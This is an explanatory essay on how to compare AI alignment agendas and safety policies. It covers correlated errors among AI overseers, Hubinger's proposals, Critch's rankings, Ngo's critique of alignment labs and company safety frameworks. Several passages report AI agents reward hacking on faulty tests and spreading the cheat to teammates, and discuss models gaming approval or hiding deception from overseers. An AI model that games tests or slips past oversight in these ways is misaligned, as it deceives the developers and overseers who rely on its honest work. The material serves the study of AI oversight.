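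The best models' errors are no more independent than those of weaker models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. The models came from three companies and were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Errors may be even more correlated in forecasting, which an overseer has to do when it predicts whether a plan will cause harm. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

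Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. This mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5% against 93.3%), but it did better on a separate set of safety questions (71.3% against 68.0%). A developer therefore can't choose a panel by independence alone, and needs some questions with trusted answers to find out which panel is best for the job.

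### What redundancy can still do

Redundancy can still help when errors are correlated. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, running 48 programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, against about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

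Even so, combining the programs in threes and taking a majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. Voting could not remove mistakes that most of a trio shared, such as using the wrong circle in a geometry calculation, which many agents had done. Some trios still failed 419 times. Using a different programming language or an agent from a different company did not reliably prevent such mistakes.

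Overseers could also each have a veto instead of deciding by majority vote, so that a dangerous action gets through only when all of them miss it. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while the best judge alone was wrong on 282. If each error had meant missing a dangerous action, nine overseers with vetoes would have let through less than a fifth as many as the best one alone. That is a large improvement, though independent judges would almost never have all been wrong at once. Nine overseers with vetoes would also block more harmless actions than one.

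### Cheating that spreads between agents

These studies tested models that answered separately. AI agents that can see one another's work may also fail together because they influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The agents had to solve programming problems in which a correct program would fail one faulty test. They could accept the failure or report the test, but they were instructed not to write code just to pass it.

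In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. These agents failed together because they could see that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, without the collusion Dung and Mai describe, in which AI systems work together to undermine a safeguard.

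Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which used the same model as the workers. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw a cheat in the record cheated as well, even though nearly every cheat was labeled as rejected by the reviewer. An overseer can therefore judge each piece of work correctly and still fail to stop a bad method from spreading. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

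Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Susceptible models can evidently work alongside ones that resist. The effect also may not last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems.

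Vaid studied agents doing work, not overseers judging it, so the results are only indirect evidence about oversight. They suggest that developers should not let AI overseers read each other's verdicts before reaching their own. But complete isolation would also stop good influences from spreading. In networks of 256 agents, 30% were cheating by the end of the first problem if the honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% if the honest agents posted warnings. Overseers could perhaps judge separately and share their warnings afterwards.

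### Testing safeguards on the same cases

An AI from another company is therefore a weak second check. A different kind of check may be more independent. Some support for this comes from the experiment in which people took over the sentences where an AI fact-checker's confidence was lowest. The people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. Interpretability tools might also help.

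Goel and colleagues suggest that grant-makers could use similarity measures to find research projects that are unlikely to fail together. Their example is unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse harmful requests, but a later study found that the two methods work in much the same way. A funder that had supported both to diversify would have gained less than it expected.

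A funder could pay researchers to run a simple test of this kind by trying the same attacks on two safeguards. Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of the attacks. If their failures were independent, about 1% of the attacks would get past both. If 8% get past both, the second safeguard stops only a fifth of the attacks that get past the first. This test can cover only known attacks and techniques that already work well enough to try. For iterated amplification and Scientist AI, funders still have to rely mostly on reasoning like Dung and Mai's.

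## How past comparisons of agendas turned out

Researchers were comparing alignment agendas long before Dung and Mai, and some of their comparisons are now old enough to check against events. A comparison can fail by rating every agenda about the same, or by rating them differently and turning out to be wrong. Since 2016, people have asked the same questions about every proposal, listed what would have to be true for one agenda to succeed, judged organisations by their published work, and asked experts to score research areas.

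### Four questions for eleven proposals

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, reviewed eleven plans for building advanced AI with machine learning. He asked four questions about each:

- Outer alignment: if the system really pursued the objective its developers trained it on, would people like the result?
- Inner alignment: will training produce a system that pursues that objective, and not one that only appears to?
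- Training competitiveness: could a team that was ahead of its rivals afford to train a system this way without losing its lead?
- Performance competitiveness: could the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI for?

The last two questions are there because a plan can be safe and still useless. Hubinger pointed out that doing nothing is safe but doesn't make the world any better off.

One of the eleven was imitative amplification, the simplest form of iterated amplification. With unlimited training, the model would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Outer alignment therefore depends on whether such a tree would give good answers. Hubinger accepted that the people in the tree might follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose, but thought developers could address this because they would control what those people did.

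To check inner alignment, an overseer would inspect each new assistant for signs of deception. An assistant that was already deceptive might hide those signs, so Hubinger suggested checking for something simpler, such as whether the assistant picks its answers by a fixed standard and ignores their consequences. He expected imitation to train systems efficiently for mental work, though not for fine motor control. The plan would fall short on performance if the hardest problems need sudden insights that a tree of people can't reproduce.

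The proposals differ on Hubinger's questions. In a variant of amplification, the assistant learns to win the person's approval instead of imitating anyone. This might produce a more capable system, since people can often recognise a good idea they would never have had. But its safety is much harder to guarantee, because the assistant could learn to game the approval. An exploitable overseer is therefore a bigger problem for this variant than for the imitation-based one. Another proposal, STEM AI, would train a system only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never learned enough about people to trick them easily. But it was the only one of the eleven proposals that could not help with alignment research.

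Hubinger's review discusses the problem of unreliable humans under outer alignment, separately for each proposal. It also shows that all eleven proposals share another weakness, since each needs some way to check a model for deception or other dangerous behaviour. Hubinger didn't add up scores or rank the proposals. He also left out plans to replace machine learning with safer foundations, as well as international agreements not to build advanced AI. A funder therefore could not use the review to choose between amplification and agent design, or between either of them and such an agreement.

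People still use the review, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites it. Hubinger did not predict which proposal developers would adopt. Narrow reward modelling is the closest to what companies later did. It would train a system on human feedback, confine it to one kind of task, and make it halt when it met anything too unfamiliar, but companies applied similar training to general-purpose models.

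### What agent design would have to achieve

Critics and supporters of highly reliable agent design (HRAD) often disagreed about what the research was supposed to do. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020), Issa Rice described three "worlds", each a different case for the research, and noted where a sceptic would reject each one. In World 1, researchers only need to become less confused about how agents reason, and even a rough theory would help developers avoid and fix safety problems. In World 2, they need a theory exact enough to build an agent from scratch. In World 3, they need one that can predict the behaviour of any agent, including a neural network that nobody understands.

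In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) renamed these cases deconfusion, precise specification and prediction. They added a weaker case, incidental utility, which is that the research produces some useful insights. Only the first three are arguments that agent design is the most important kind of safety research and that aligning smarter-than-human AI is impossible without it. Someone who accepts only incidental utility has no reason yet to fund agent design ahead of amplification.

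A sceptic of precise specification can doubt that a precise enough theory exists, or that it would be useful once found. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build on it through two or more further levels. Economists, for example, would have such a theory if they could start from individual preferences and work up through markets to inflation and recessions. Agent design has to get from a theory of reasoning to machine learning and then to advanced AI, and Shah doubted that any theory of rationality would be precise enough for that. Dewey had doubted in 2017 that such a theory would be useful.

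Rice combined the three worlds into one logical formula. The strong claim for agent design is true if

*A* and (*B* or (*C* and *D*) or *E*)

where the letters stand for these statements:

- *A*: safety agendas based on machine learning are not promising.
- *B*: even an imprecise theory of rationality would help align AI.
- *C*: researchers can find a precise theory.
- *D*: developers can use that theory to align AI.
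- *E*: researchers can find a theory that predicts any agent.

The claim requires *A* to be true. If a funder is 75% sure that *A* is false, the claim can be at most 25% likely, however good the theory is.

The formula has no separate term for a shared objection, which makes it easy to misuse. Agendas based on machine learning rely heavily on human judgement, which is unreliable. This makes *A* more likely and seems to favour agent design. But someone still has to give the agent a goal, so the same objection also makes *D* less likely. A funder who adjusted only *A* would count a problem with both agendas as a reason to prefer agent design.

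One commenter objected that Rice's worlds treat agent design as if it had to produce safe AI by itself. The commenter proposed starting from everything mainstream researchers will have discovered by the time they can build advanced AI, then identifying the least additional research that would make it safe. Funders, in the commenter's view, should support the questions most likely to be part of that additional research. By this test, agent design could be an overwhelming priority even if it supplied only one of several missing parts.

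### Judging organisations by their papers

From 2016 to 2021, the writer Larks published an annual guide for donors that compared organisations rather than agendas. Larks read what each group had published in the past year, compared it with the group's budget, and estimated how long its savings would last. Larks gave papers more weight than outreach, partly because they were easier to measure. The final judgement was still subjective, and Larks admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science".

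The 2018 entry on MIRI shows a case where this method fails. MIRI had just announced that it would keep most of its results private. It published almost nothing that year and planned to spend about $4.8 million the next. Larks accepted that some results might be too dangerous to publish, but an organisation that had found nothing could give donors the same explanation. Larks suggested that large donors might read the private work and vouch for it. In 2020, Soares said that a programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Until then, donors who relied on MIRI's publications had little to judge it by.

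In another of the reviews, Larks called MIRI's work a "long-shot bet" on MIRI's own view of the strategic situation, but considered MIRI "basically irreplaceable" if that view was right, which Larks did not try to settle. Krakovna's reason for keeping MIRI in a portfolio was similar. The 2018 guide contrasts research on present machine learning with research on superintelligence and suggests organisations for donors who favour each, but leaves open which is more valuable.

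Objections that apply to every agenda barely affect such a comparison, because one group may still write more good papers per dollar than another even if human judgement is too unreliable for any agenda to work. The method also favours established organisations over new ones, which Larks thought was right for donors who didn't know the people involved.

In 2021, Larks asked organisations which other group they would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers, among others, was the clear winner. After six years of comparing organisations, Larks gave that year's donation to the same fund, leaving the choice to another grant-maker. Larks published the decision in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. A later survey, Gavin's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, refers to "the late Larks reviews"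 and says that its own main purpose is not to direct donations.

### Critch's ten research areas

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch gave ten areas "entirely subjective" scores for how much they would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how neglected each area was and forecast how neglected it would be in 2030.

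| Research area | Helpfulness, out of 10 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Training several AI agents together | 2 | 4 | 0 |
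| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Agent foundations, which includes MIRI's agent design work, received only 3 for helpfulness, although Critch ranked it first for what it teaches researchers about the risk. He argued that people need to understand the basic operations of agents very well, because if AI systems do something a million times, each instance must be about 99.99994% likely to be safe for there to be even a 55% chance that none of them causes a disaster. But the same understanding could help someone build a powerful and harmful system. He thought work aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful, while an arbitrary contribution might not be. One reader noticed that the table doesn't distinguish an area that does little from one that could do both great good and great harm.

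Preference learning, which covers training on human feedback, came last for a different reason. Companies would pay for it anyway because it helps them make products people want. Critch made a similar complaint about alignment research in general, arguing that progress lets companies release powerful systems sooner and leaves governments less time to agree on rules. Alignment research also tends to focus on one person and one AI system, whereas he expected much of the danger to come from interactions among many people and many systems. This shared objection lowered the scores of a whole class of research, so accountability and group decision-making ranked above it.

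One newsletter writer disagreed, arguing that alignment was harder relative to governance than Critch supposed. The writer put the chance of an existentially bad alignment failure at about 10% if nobody made a special effort to prevent one. Critch's ranking of the ten areas depends as much on the relative difficulty of alignment and governance as on anything about the areas themselves.

Critch's forecasts of neglect have held up well so far. By 2025, interpretability had far more researchers than agent foundations. Companies also adopted training on human feedback, as he expected. These events show that he was good at predicting which subjects would become popular, but not whether interpretability deserved a score of 8 or agent foundations a 3.

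### The 2025 expert survey

For *Expert Survey* (2025), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 took part. Respondents rated only the areas they knew, scoring two statements about each from 1 to 5. The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had enough answers.

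| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Testing for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
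| 47 | Iterated amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.89 | 9 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 10 |
| 59 | Embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they reason about) | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| 69 | Training on AI feedback | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 10 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training finds solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

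Practical tests of dangerous abilities scored highest in the survey, though that result is based on only three or four people's ratings, and general theory of machine learning scored lowest. The agendas that Dewey compared in 2017 ranked close together in the lower half. Iterated amplification came 47th, while decision theory and embedded agency, two of the main topics in agent design, came 53rd and 59th. If two of amplification's nine raters had marked it one point lower on both questions, its score would have dropped to about 11.3, below decision theory's. The survey is therefore little help in choosing between these agendas.

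O'Brien and colleagues recruited many of the respondents by writing to people who had published in the relevant areas, and they acknowledge that some may have favoured their own subjects. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check whether this happened. The questions also suit some research better than others. A method meant to stop a superintelligent system from taking over scores well only if it produces measurable progress within two years, and it scores no higher for preventing a disaster much larger than 100 deaths.

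The respondents did not score shared objections. Someone who thought human judges too unreliable could rate debate lower for that reason. Different people rated decision theory, and they may have given the same doubt more weight or none. Parts of the shared problem were listed as separate research areas. Managing conflicts between values ranked tenth, though only four people rated it, and better ways of finding out what people want ranked 43rd. The survey did not cover governance.

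O'Brien and colleagues said they ran the survey partly because funders without such guidance might follow the most visible laboratories or the prevailing kind of research. A survey can only partly correct this, since what researchers consider promising depends in part on what their field already funds. One exception is training on AI feedback, which ranked 69th despite wide use by companies, perhaps because respondents thought another $10 million would add little to what companies already spend.

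### What became of the two agendas of 2017

Iterated amplification had its best chance of being developed at OpenAI, where Christiano worked. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and has since become a critic of the company, gives an account in *What just happened?*. Around 2018, iterated amplification was the most discussed of three related plans for supervising AI too capable for people to check unaided. The others were debate and recursive reward modelling. Ngo writes that, whatever the plans' theoretical merits, their inventors' engineering work immediately went into reinforcement learning from human feedback instead.

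That work began with simple behaviours in toy environments, then moved on to language models and produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better. OpenAI also built WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. Some of its developers saw it as an alignment project because being able to look things up might make a model more honest. A researcher on the ChatGPT team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". It used much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas from InstructGPT.

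In this account, the publicly released systems came from feedback training, without the repeated rounds of amplification that Christiano had proposed. Amplification's high safety tax may be part of the reason. Companies don't publish all the details of their training, so some may have used parts of amplification privately.

Several people helped develop both feedback training and iterated amplification, and both methods rely on human judgement. But ordinary feedback training leaves out the assistants that were supposed to help the person judge better. It also changes what the system learns to do. Ngo points out that Christiano's case for amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitation, while the OpenAI papers added feedback training because it made models perform better. In Hubinger's terms, developers adopted the approval signal without the amplification, and he thought a system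 might game that signal.

Feedback training is therefore related to iterated amplification, but it is not an early version that only needs scaling up, so ChatGPT's success is weak evidence that amplification works. Likewise, a feedback-trained model learning to please its raters instead of being right is weak evidence against the imitative version of amplification, which does not reward pleasing the rater.

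Agent design has had less influence on how companies build AI. Ngo writes that developers have come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, the leading systems were built without the theory that World 2 requires. MIRI's researchers did produce mathematics, including a method for assigning probabilities to logical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

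The weaker versions of the case are harder to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the useful results to have very simple cores that might fit in three paragraphs. A developer who had read those paragraphs might avoid a mistake without leaving any trace of the theory in the finished system. Agent foundations research has also had some incidental utility, though this is far short of a theory that makes AI safe. Critch used it to support his claim that institutions cooperate more easily when they can see how one another's systems work, and he thought enabling this cooperation might be the most important use of interpretability.

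Ngo is now enthusiastic about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks that other people have built without it. He thinks MIRI and Christiano both overlooked this possibility because they saw understanding intelligence mainly as a way to build safe AI from scratch. That may be unfair to MIRI, since Rice quotes Soares as arguing that a better grasp of reasoning would help people understand the first general AI systems and deal with many different failures in them.

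### Forecasting AI and choosing an agenda

Christiano proposed an agenda and also made a forecast. He argued that researchers should prepare for "prosaic" AI, meaning powerful systems that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He also expected a more gradual rise in capabilities than Yudkowsky did. Ngo, who is critical of Christiano's later choices, thinks events have vindicated Christiano on both points.

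The forecast matters to a choice between agendas because a method for aligning neural networks helps little if advanced AI turns out to be something else. As an example with invented figures, suppose that in 2017 a funder thought there was a 50% chance that advanced AI would consist of neural networks. Agenda P has a 10% chance of making such AI safe and is useless otherwise. Agenda Q has a 2% chance if AI consists of neural networks and a 10% chance if it rests on a new theory. P's overall chance is 5% and Q's is 6%, so the funder prefers Q. Once it becomes clear that AI will consist of neural networks, P's chance is 10% and Q's is 2%, so the funder now prefers P.

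The news makes P five times as good as Q, but P is still 90% likely to fail, and nobody has learned anything about whether its method works. Christiano's forecast similarly supports working on neural networks, but it is much weaker evidence about whether iterated amplification is the right work to do on them.

The success of Christiano's forecasts doesn't refute MIRI either. Some people who disagreed with him believed that prosaic AI was coming but that aligning it was probably infeasible, and Ngo understands MIRI to have used this claim to justify trying to build AI on its own theory. Someone who held that view could accept everything that has happened since 2017 and conclude that the world is in more danger. Ngo describes the opposite error at OpenAI, where people took the forecasts' success as evidence for the company's research directions and overall strategy, which the forecasts had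 not tested.

### Why outcomes are weak evidence

An agenda can advance because people fund it, whatever its merits. Suppose two agendas are equally promising in Kitcher's simpler model, with *p* at 0.3 and *k* at 0.02. If one has a hundred researchers and the other has eight, the larger agenda is almost six times as likely to succeed (about 26% versus 4%). A funder who then rewarded it for its results would widen the gap.

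Commercial value has a similar effect. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, which gave any company a reason to use feedback training. Christiano has argued that feedback training mattered little to ChatGPT and that ordinary training on good conversations would have had much the same effect, but Ngo doubts this. Either way, when a method spreads because it improves products, that shows that companies can afford it, but not that it would keep a more capable system safe.

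A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a modest probability was accurate. Dewey gave MIRI's theory a 20% chance of helping, or 10% once he allowed for rival research. If it never helps, that result was 80% likely on the first figure and 90% likely on the second, so it favours the lower estimate by only nine to eight. To find out whether such estimates are accurate, a funder would need many of them, recorded in advance, for agendas that had since ended.

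None of these agendas has been fully tested, because each is meant for systems that people can no longer reliably supervise or correct. AI already does better than people at some things, including persuasion, but developers can still withdraw a faulty model and train another. Feedback training may work tolerably well until developers can no longer do that, as Soares would expect.

Some of the steps an agenda relies on can be tested sooner. Hubinger's proposals all need a way to catch dangerous behaviour in a model, and researchers can test one by deliberately making small models misaligned and seeing whether overseers notice. Research on such models came 22nd in the survey, ahead of debate, amplification and agent design. If overseers regularly missed planted faults in a weak model, that would be strong evidence against plans that depend on finding subtler ones in a stronger model. Even if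 overseers caught every planted fault, the plans would still need to pass the harder test on stronger models.

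## Whether comparison with rivals excuses too much

A flaw that every agenda shares doesn't affect how a funder ranks them. In the earlier example, agenda A was the best of three whether the chance of solving the shared problem was 0.5 or 0.1. A funder who wanted only a ranking had no reason to find out which figure was right, or to pay anyone to improve the chance. If every funder chooses this way, the flaw may never be fixed, even if each choice is sensible.

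Competition sometimes removes a shared flaw when buyers can see the fix and will pay for it. If every used car on the market has worn brakes, for example, a dealer who replaces them can sell more cars under those conditions. But customers can't easily tell how safe an AI model is, and much of the harm from an unsafe one would fall on people who never bought it. A company that accepts much higher costs or weaker performance to fix the shared flaw may lose business to rivals that don't fix it.

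Researchers often compare their work with what would have happened if they hadn't done it, which nobody can inspect the way a used-car buyer can inspect the other cars.

### Choosing the alternative to suit oneself

Ngo argued in August 2026 that comparisons of this kind had badly misled alignment researchers. In *What just happened?*, he describes the field's plan as advancing alignment faster than capabilities. People who followed the plan justified a project by how much better the world would be with it than without it. People can imagine the world without the project in many ways, so someone with a salary or a reputation at stake can choose the version that favours what they already want to do.

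Suppose a project teaches researchers something about safety but also speeds up the arrival of powerful AI. The same work can look better or worse depending on what would have happened without it. If nobody else would have done the work, powerful AI arrives six months sooner. If a rival would have done it a month later, powerful AI arrives only one month sooner. If that rival would also have been careless, the project starts to look like a contribution to safety.

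Ngo's main example is training on human feedback. Its inventors presented it as a first step towards supervising AI that people can't check unaided, but most of the later steps, such as iterated amplification, never came. Meanwhile, the training made chatbots far more useful. Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and in 2020 helped start work on its first large language model, Gopher. He then led the development of Sparrow, a model trained on human feedback. The Sparrow paper presented the work as improving alignment, but Ngo considers the work important to the later development of Gemini, Google's commercial model. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said afterwards that developers had needed this training "to build a real chatbot".

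Anthropic's first paper described training a general assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and presented this as tackling alignment directly. Ngo objects that few such assistants existed at the time, so the company was inventing a new kind of product to have something to align.

Some people at DeepMind had argued that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than reinforcement learning, so speeding up their development would be good for safety. Researchers at all three companies then added reinforcement learning to their language models. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. It is weaker evidence than he suggests, because someone could honestly believe that adding a little reinforcement learning to a language model is safer than building a whole system with it.

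Comparison with rivals can mislead even when people choose the baseline honestly. Ngo expects that the team behind ChatGPT justified its release by reasoning that somebody else would otherwise release something similar. But the group most likely to do so was also made up of researchers who cared about alignment and were reasoning in the same way. If there were three such laboratories, one holding back alone might slow progress by a month, while all three holding back might slow it by two years. Each could truthfully say that its own restraint would gain only a month, even though together they could gain two years.

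### Overhang arguments

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that could let AI improve suddenly. For example, if developers build a capable system with only a few chips while many more are available, they can quickly scale it up. People have discussed this danger since at least 2008. Some later used it to argue for speeding up, on the theory that using the resources now would prevent a sharper jump later.

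The argument is sound under some conditions. Suppose a limited supply of chips prevents anyone from building AI above a certain level before 2035. Developers will reach that level in 2035 whether they start in 2027 or 2033, but starting in 2027 spreads the progress over eight years instead of two, which gives everyone more time to notice problems. But if chips don't impose a limit, developers who start in 2027 will just reach that level sooner.

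Christiano made several arguments of this kind. He wrote that if investors neglected AI agents while the agents were still weak, this would create "dry tinder", because money would rush in later and pay for all the easy improvements at once. He also argued that doing without feedback training would leave people underestimating AI for longer, so that change would be more abrupt when they found out. And he preferred a world in which training transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, since spending would then have less room to leap. (Ngo adds that Christiano did not support the scaling-up of GPT-2.)

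Each argument assumes that something else will limit progress later. Ngo objects that different people have used this reasoning to defend speeding up investment, algorithms and public understanding of AI, which leaves few other things that could limit progress. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is always whatever safety researchers have not yet decided to work on.

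The supply of chips was the strongest remaining candidate. Ngo recalls Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help use up spare computing power. Ngo later heard of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to that spare power. In the first nine months of 2025, AI investment accounted for 39% of the growth in US output. Several safety researchers now also take seriously the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself through better software alone. Ngo doesn't expect this, but points out that people who do can't also rely on hardware to slow progress.

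An overhang argument is hard to refute afterwards, because its defenders can always imagine a worse history. Beforehand, a funder can ask anyone who wants to speed up one input which other input will still be scarce in five years, and why they expect nobody to expand it. They should be able to answer both questions.

### Replies to Ngo

One commenter on Ngo's series of posts offered a simpler explanation of what went wrong: capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment. Drawing attention to powerful AI was also bound to make some people race to build it. If no available approach would have produced more alignment progress relative to capabilities progress, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake.

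That may explain the result, but it is a poor defence of the method. If capabilities are easier to advance, a project that helps both will tend to help capabilities more. Researchers who knew this had reason to be stricter about these projects, and any claim that such a project favoured alignment needed better evidence than usual.

Another commenter asked what the ratio would have been if nobody had publicly worked on alignment. Nobody knows, so Ngo can't show how much later ChatGPT would have appeared without alignment researchers, and the researchers can't show that a careless rival would have taken their place. Ngo admits he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. His narrower conclusion is that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. Even this depends on some view of what would have happened without them,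 though a rough one may be enough.

Dai put more weight on a general human weakness at strategy and philosophy. Before the events Ngo describes, MIRI had itself planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo replied that MIRI's plan failed gracefully because its first step was to develop a theory rather than spend large sums on systems nobody understood.

Some readers doubted that firm rules would work better than estimating consequences, because people can also choose the rule that suits them. Researchers who all value integrity may disagree about whether it forbids work on capabilities. One answer was that a community notices when a member drops a rule, but can mistake a changed estimate of consequences for a response to new evidence.

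The most awkward reply for funders came from a researcher whose group had worked out by early 2023 that language models would do better with space to write out their reasoning and software to organise their work. The group expected this to advance capabilities, so it wrote nothing about the idea and kept studying theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," the researcher wrote in the comments on *What just happened?*. A funder who compares agendas by their visible results will reward a group that publishes such an idea over one that had the same idea and withheld it.

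Ngo suggests that people choose as if they were deciding for many others in the same position, which would address the problem in the example of the three laboratories above. He also wants them to state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and to say when those beliefs change. A laboratory that builds a larger model because safety research needs one could announce what the research is supposed to find and by when. Companies already make public commitments roughly like this about when they will release a system.

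### Safe enough, or safer than a rival

Engineers in other dangerous industries use safety cases to decide whether to deploy a system. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain that a safety case must show that the system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use. This standard is absolute in that it doesn't compare the system with rivals, but it allows some risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

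A company can instead make its safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI will not release a model with certain dangerous capabilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may make the change only if three conditions hold:

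- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. The reasoning behind the clause has some merit. If anybody can already use a rival's unprotected model to help make a weapon, strict safeguards on a second model prevent less harm than they otherwise would. The third condition also rules out the worst kind of race, in which two companies take turns lowering their safeguards below each other's. But the least careful developer still sets the minimum, and every other developer may lower its safeguards to just above that level.

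The first condition is weaker than it looks, because small increases add up. Suppose reckless developers have already created a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a company decides that raising the existing risk by a tenth isn't meaningful. Its release brings the total to 1.1%. The next company then raises that new total by a tenth. After ten such releases the risk is 2.6%, and after twenty-five it is almost 11%, although no company considered its own increase meaningful. To prevent this, companies would have to measure the increase from a fixed starting point.

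OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its internal safety group makes an ordinary decision about whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce this publicly.

### What changed in 2026

OpenAI published a stricter rule in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. If a model's remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" until further measures reduce them enough. The rule doesn't mention rivals. It also covers smaller disasters, starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The older framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI said the two documents together describe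 its practices, so it had both an absolute rule and the older framework's clause about rivals. The two conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI largely decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had previously committed to reducing its models' "absolute risk levels to acceptable levels", whatever other developers did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals from a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. At each level of danger, the recommendations call for a "strong argument" that particular kinds of catastrophe will not follow, which is close to a safety case. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it has promised to stay in line with them when it is confident that the other relevant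 developers are doing so.

Anthropic's main reason is a comparison with a hypothetical alternative in which one careful developer pauses while others carry on. Those with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's clause is stricter in this respect, because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system.

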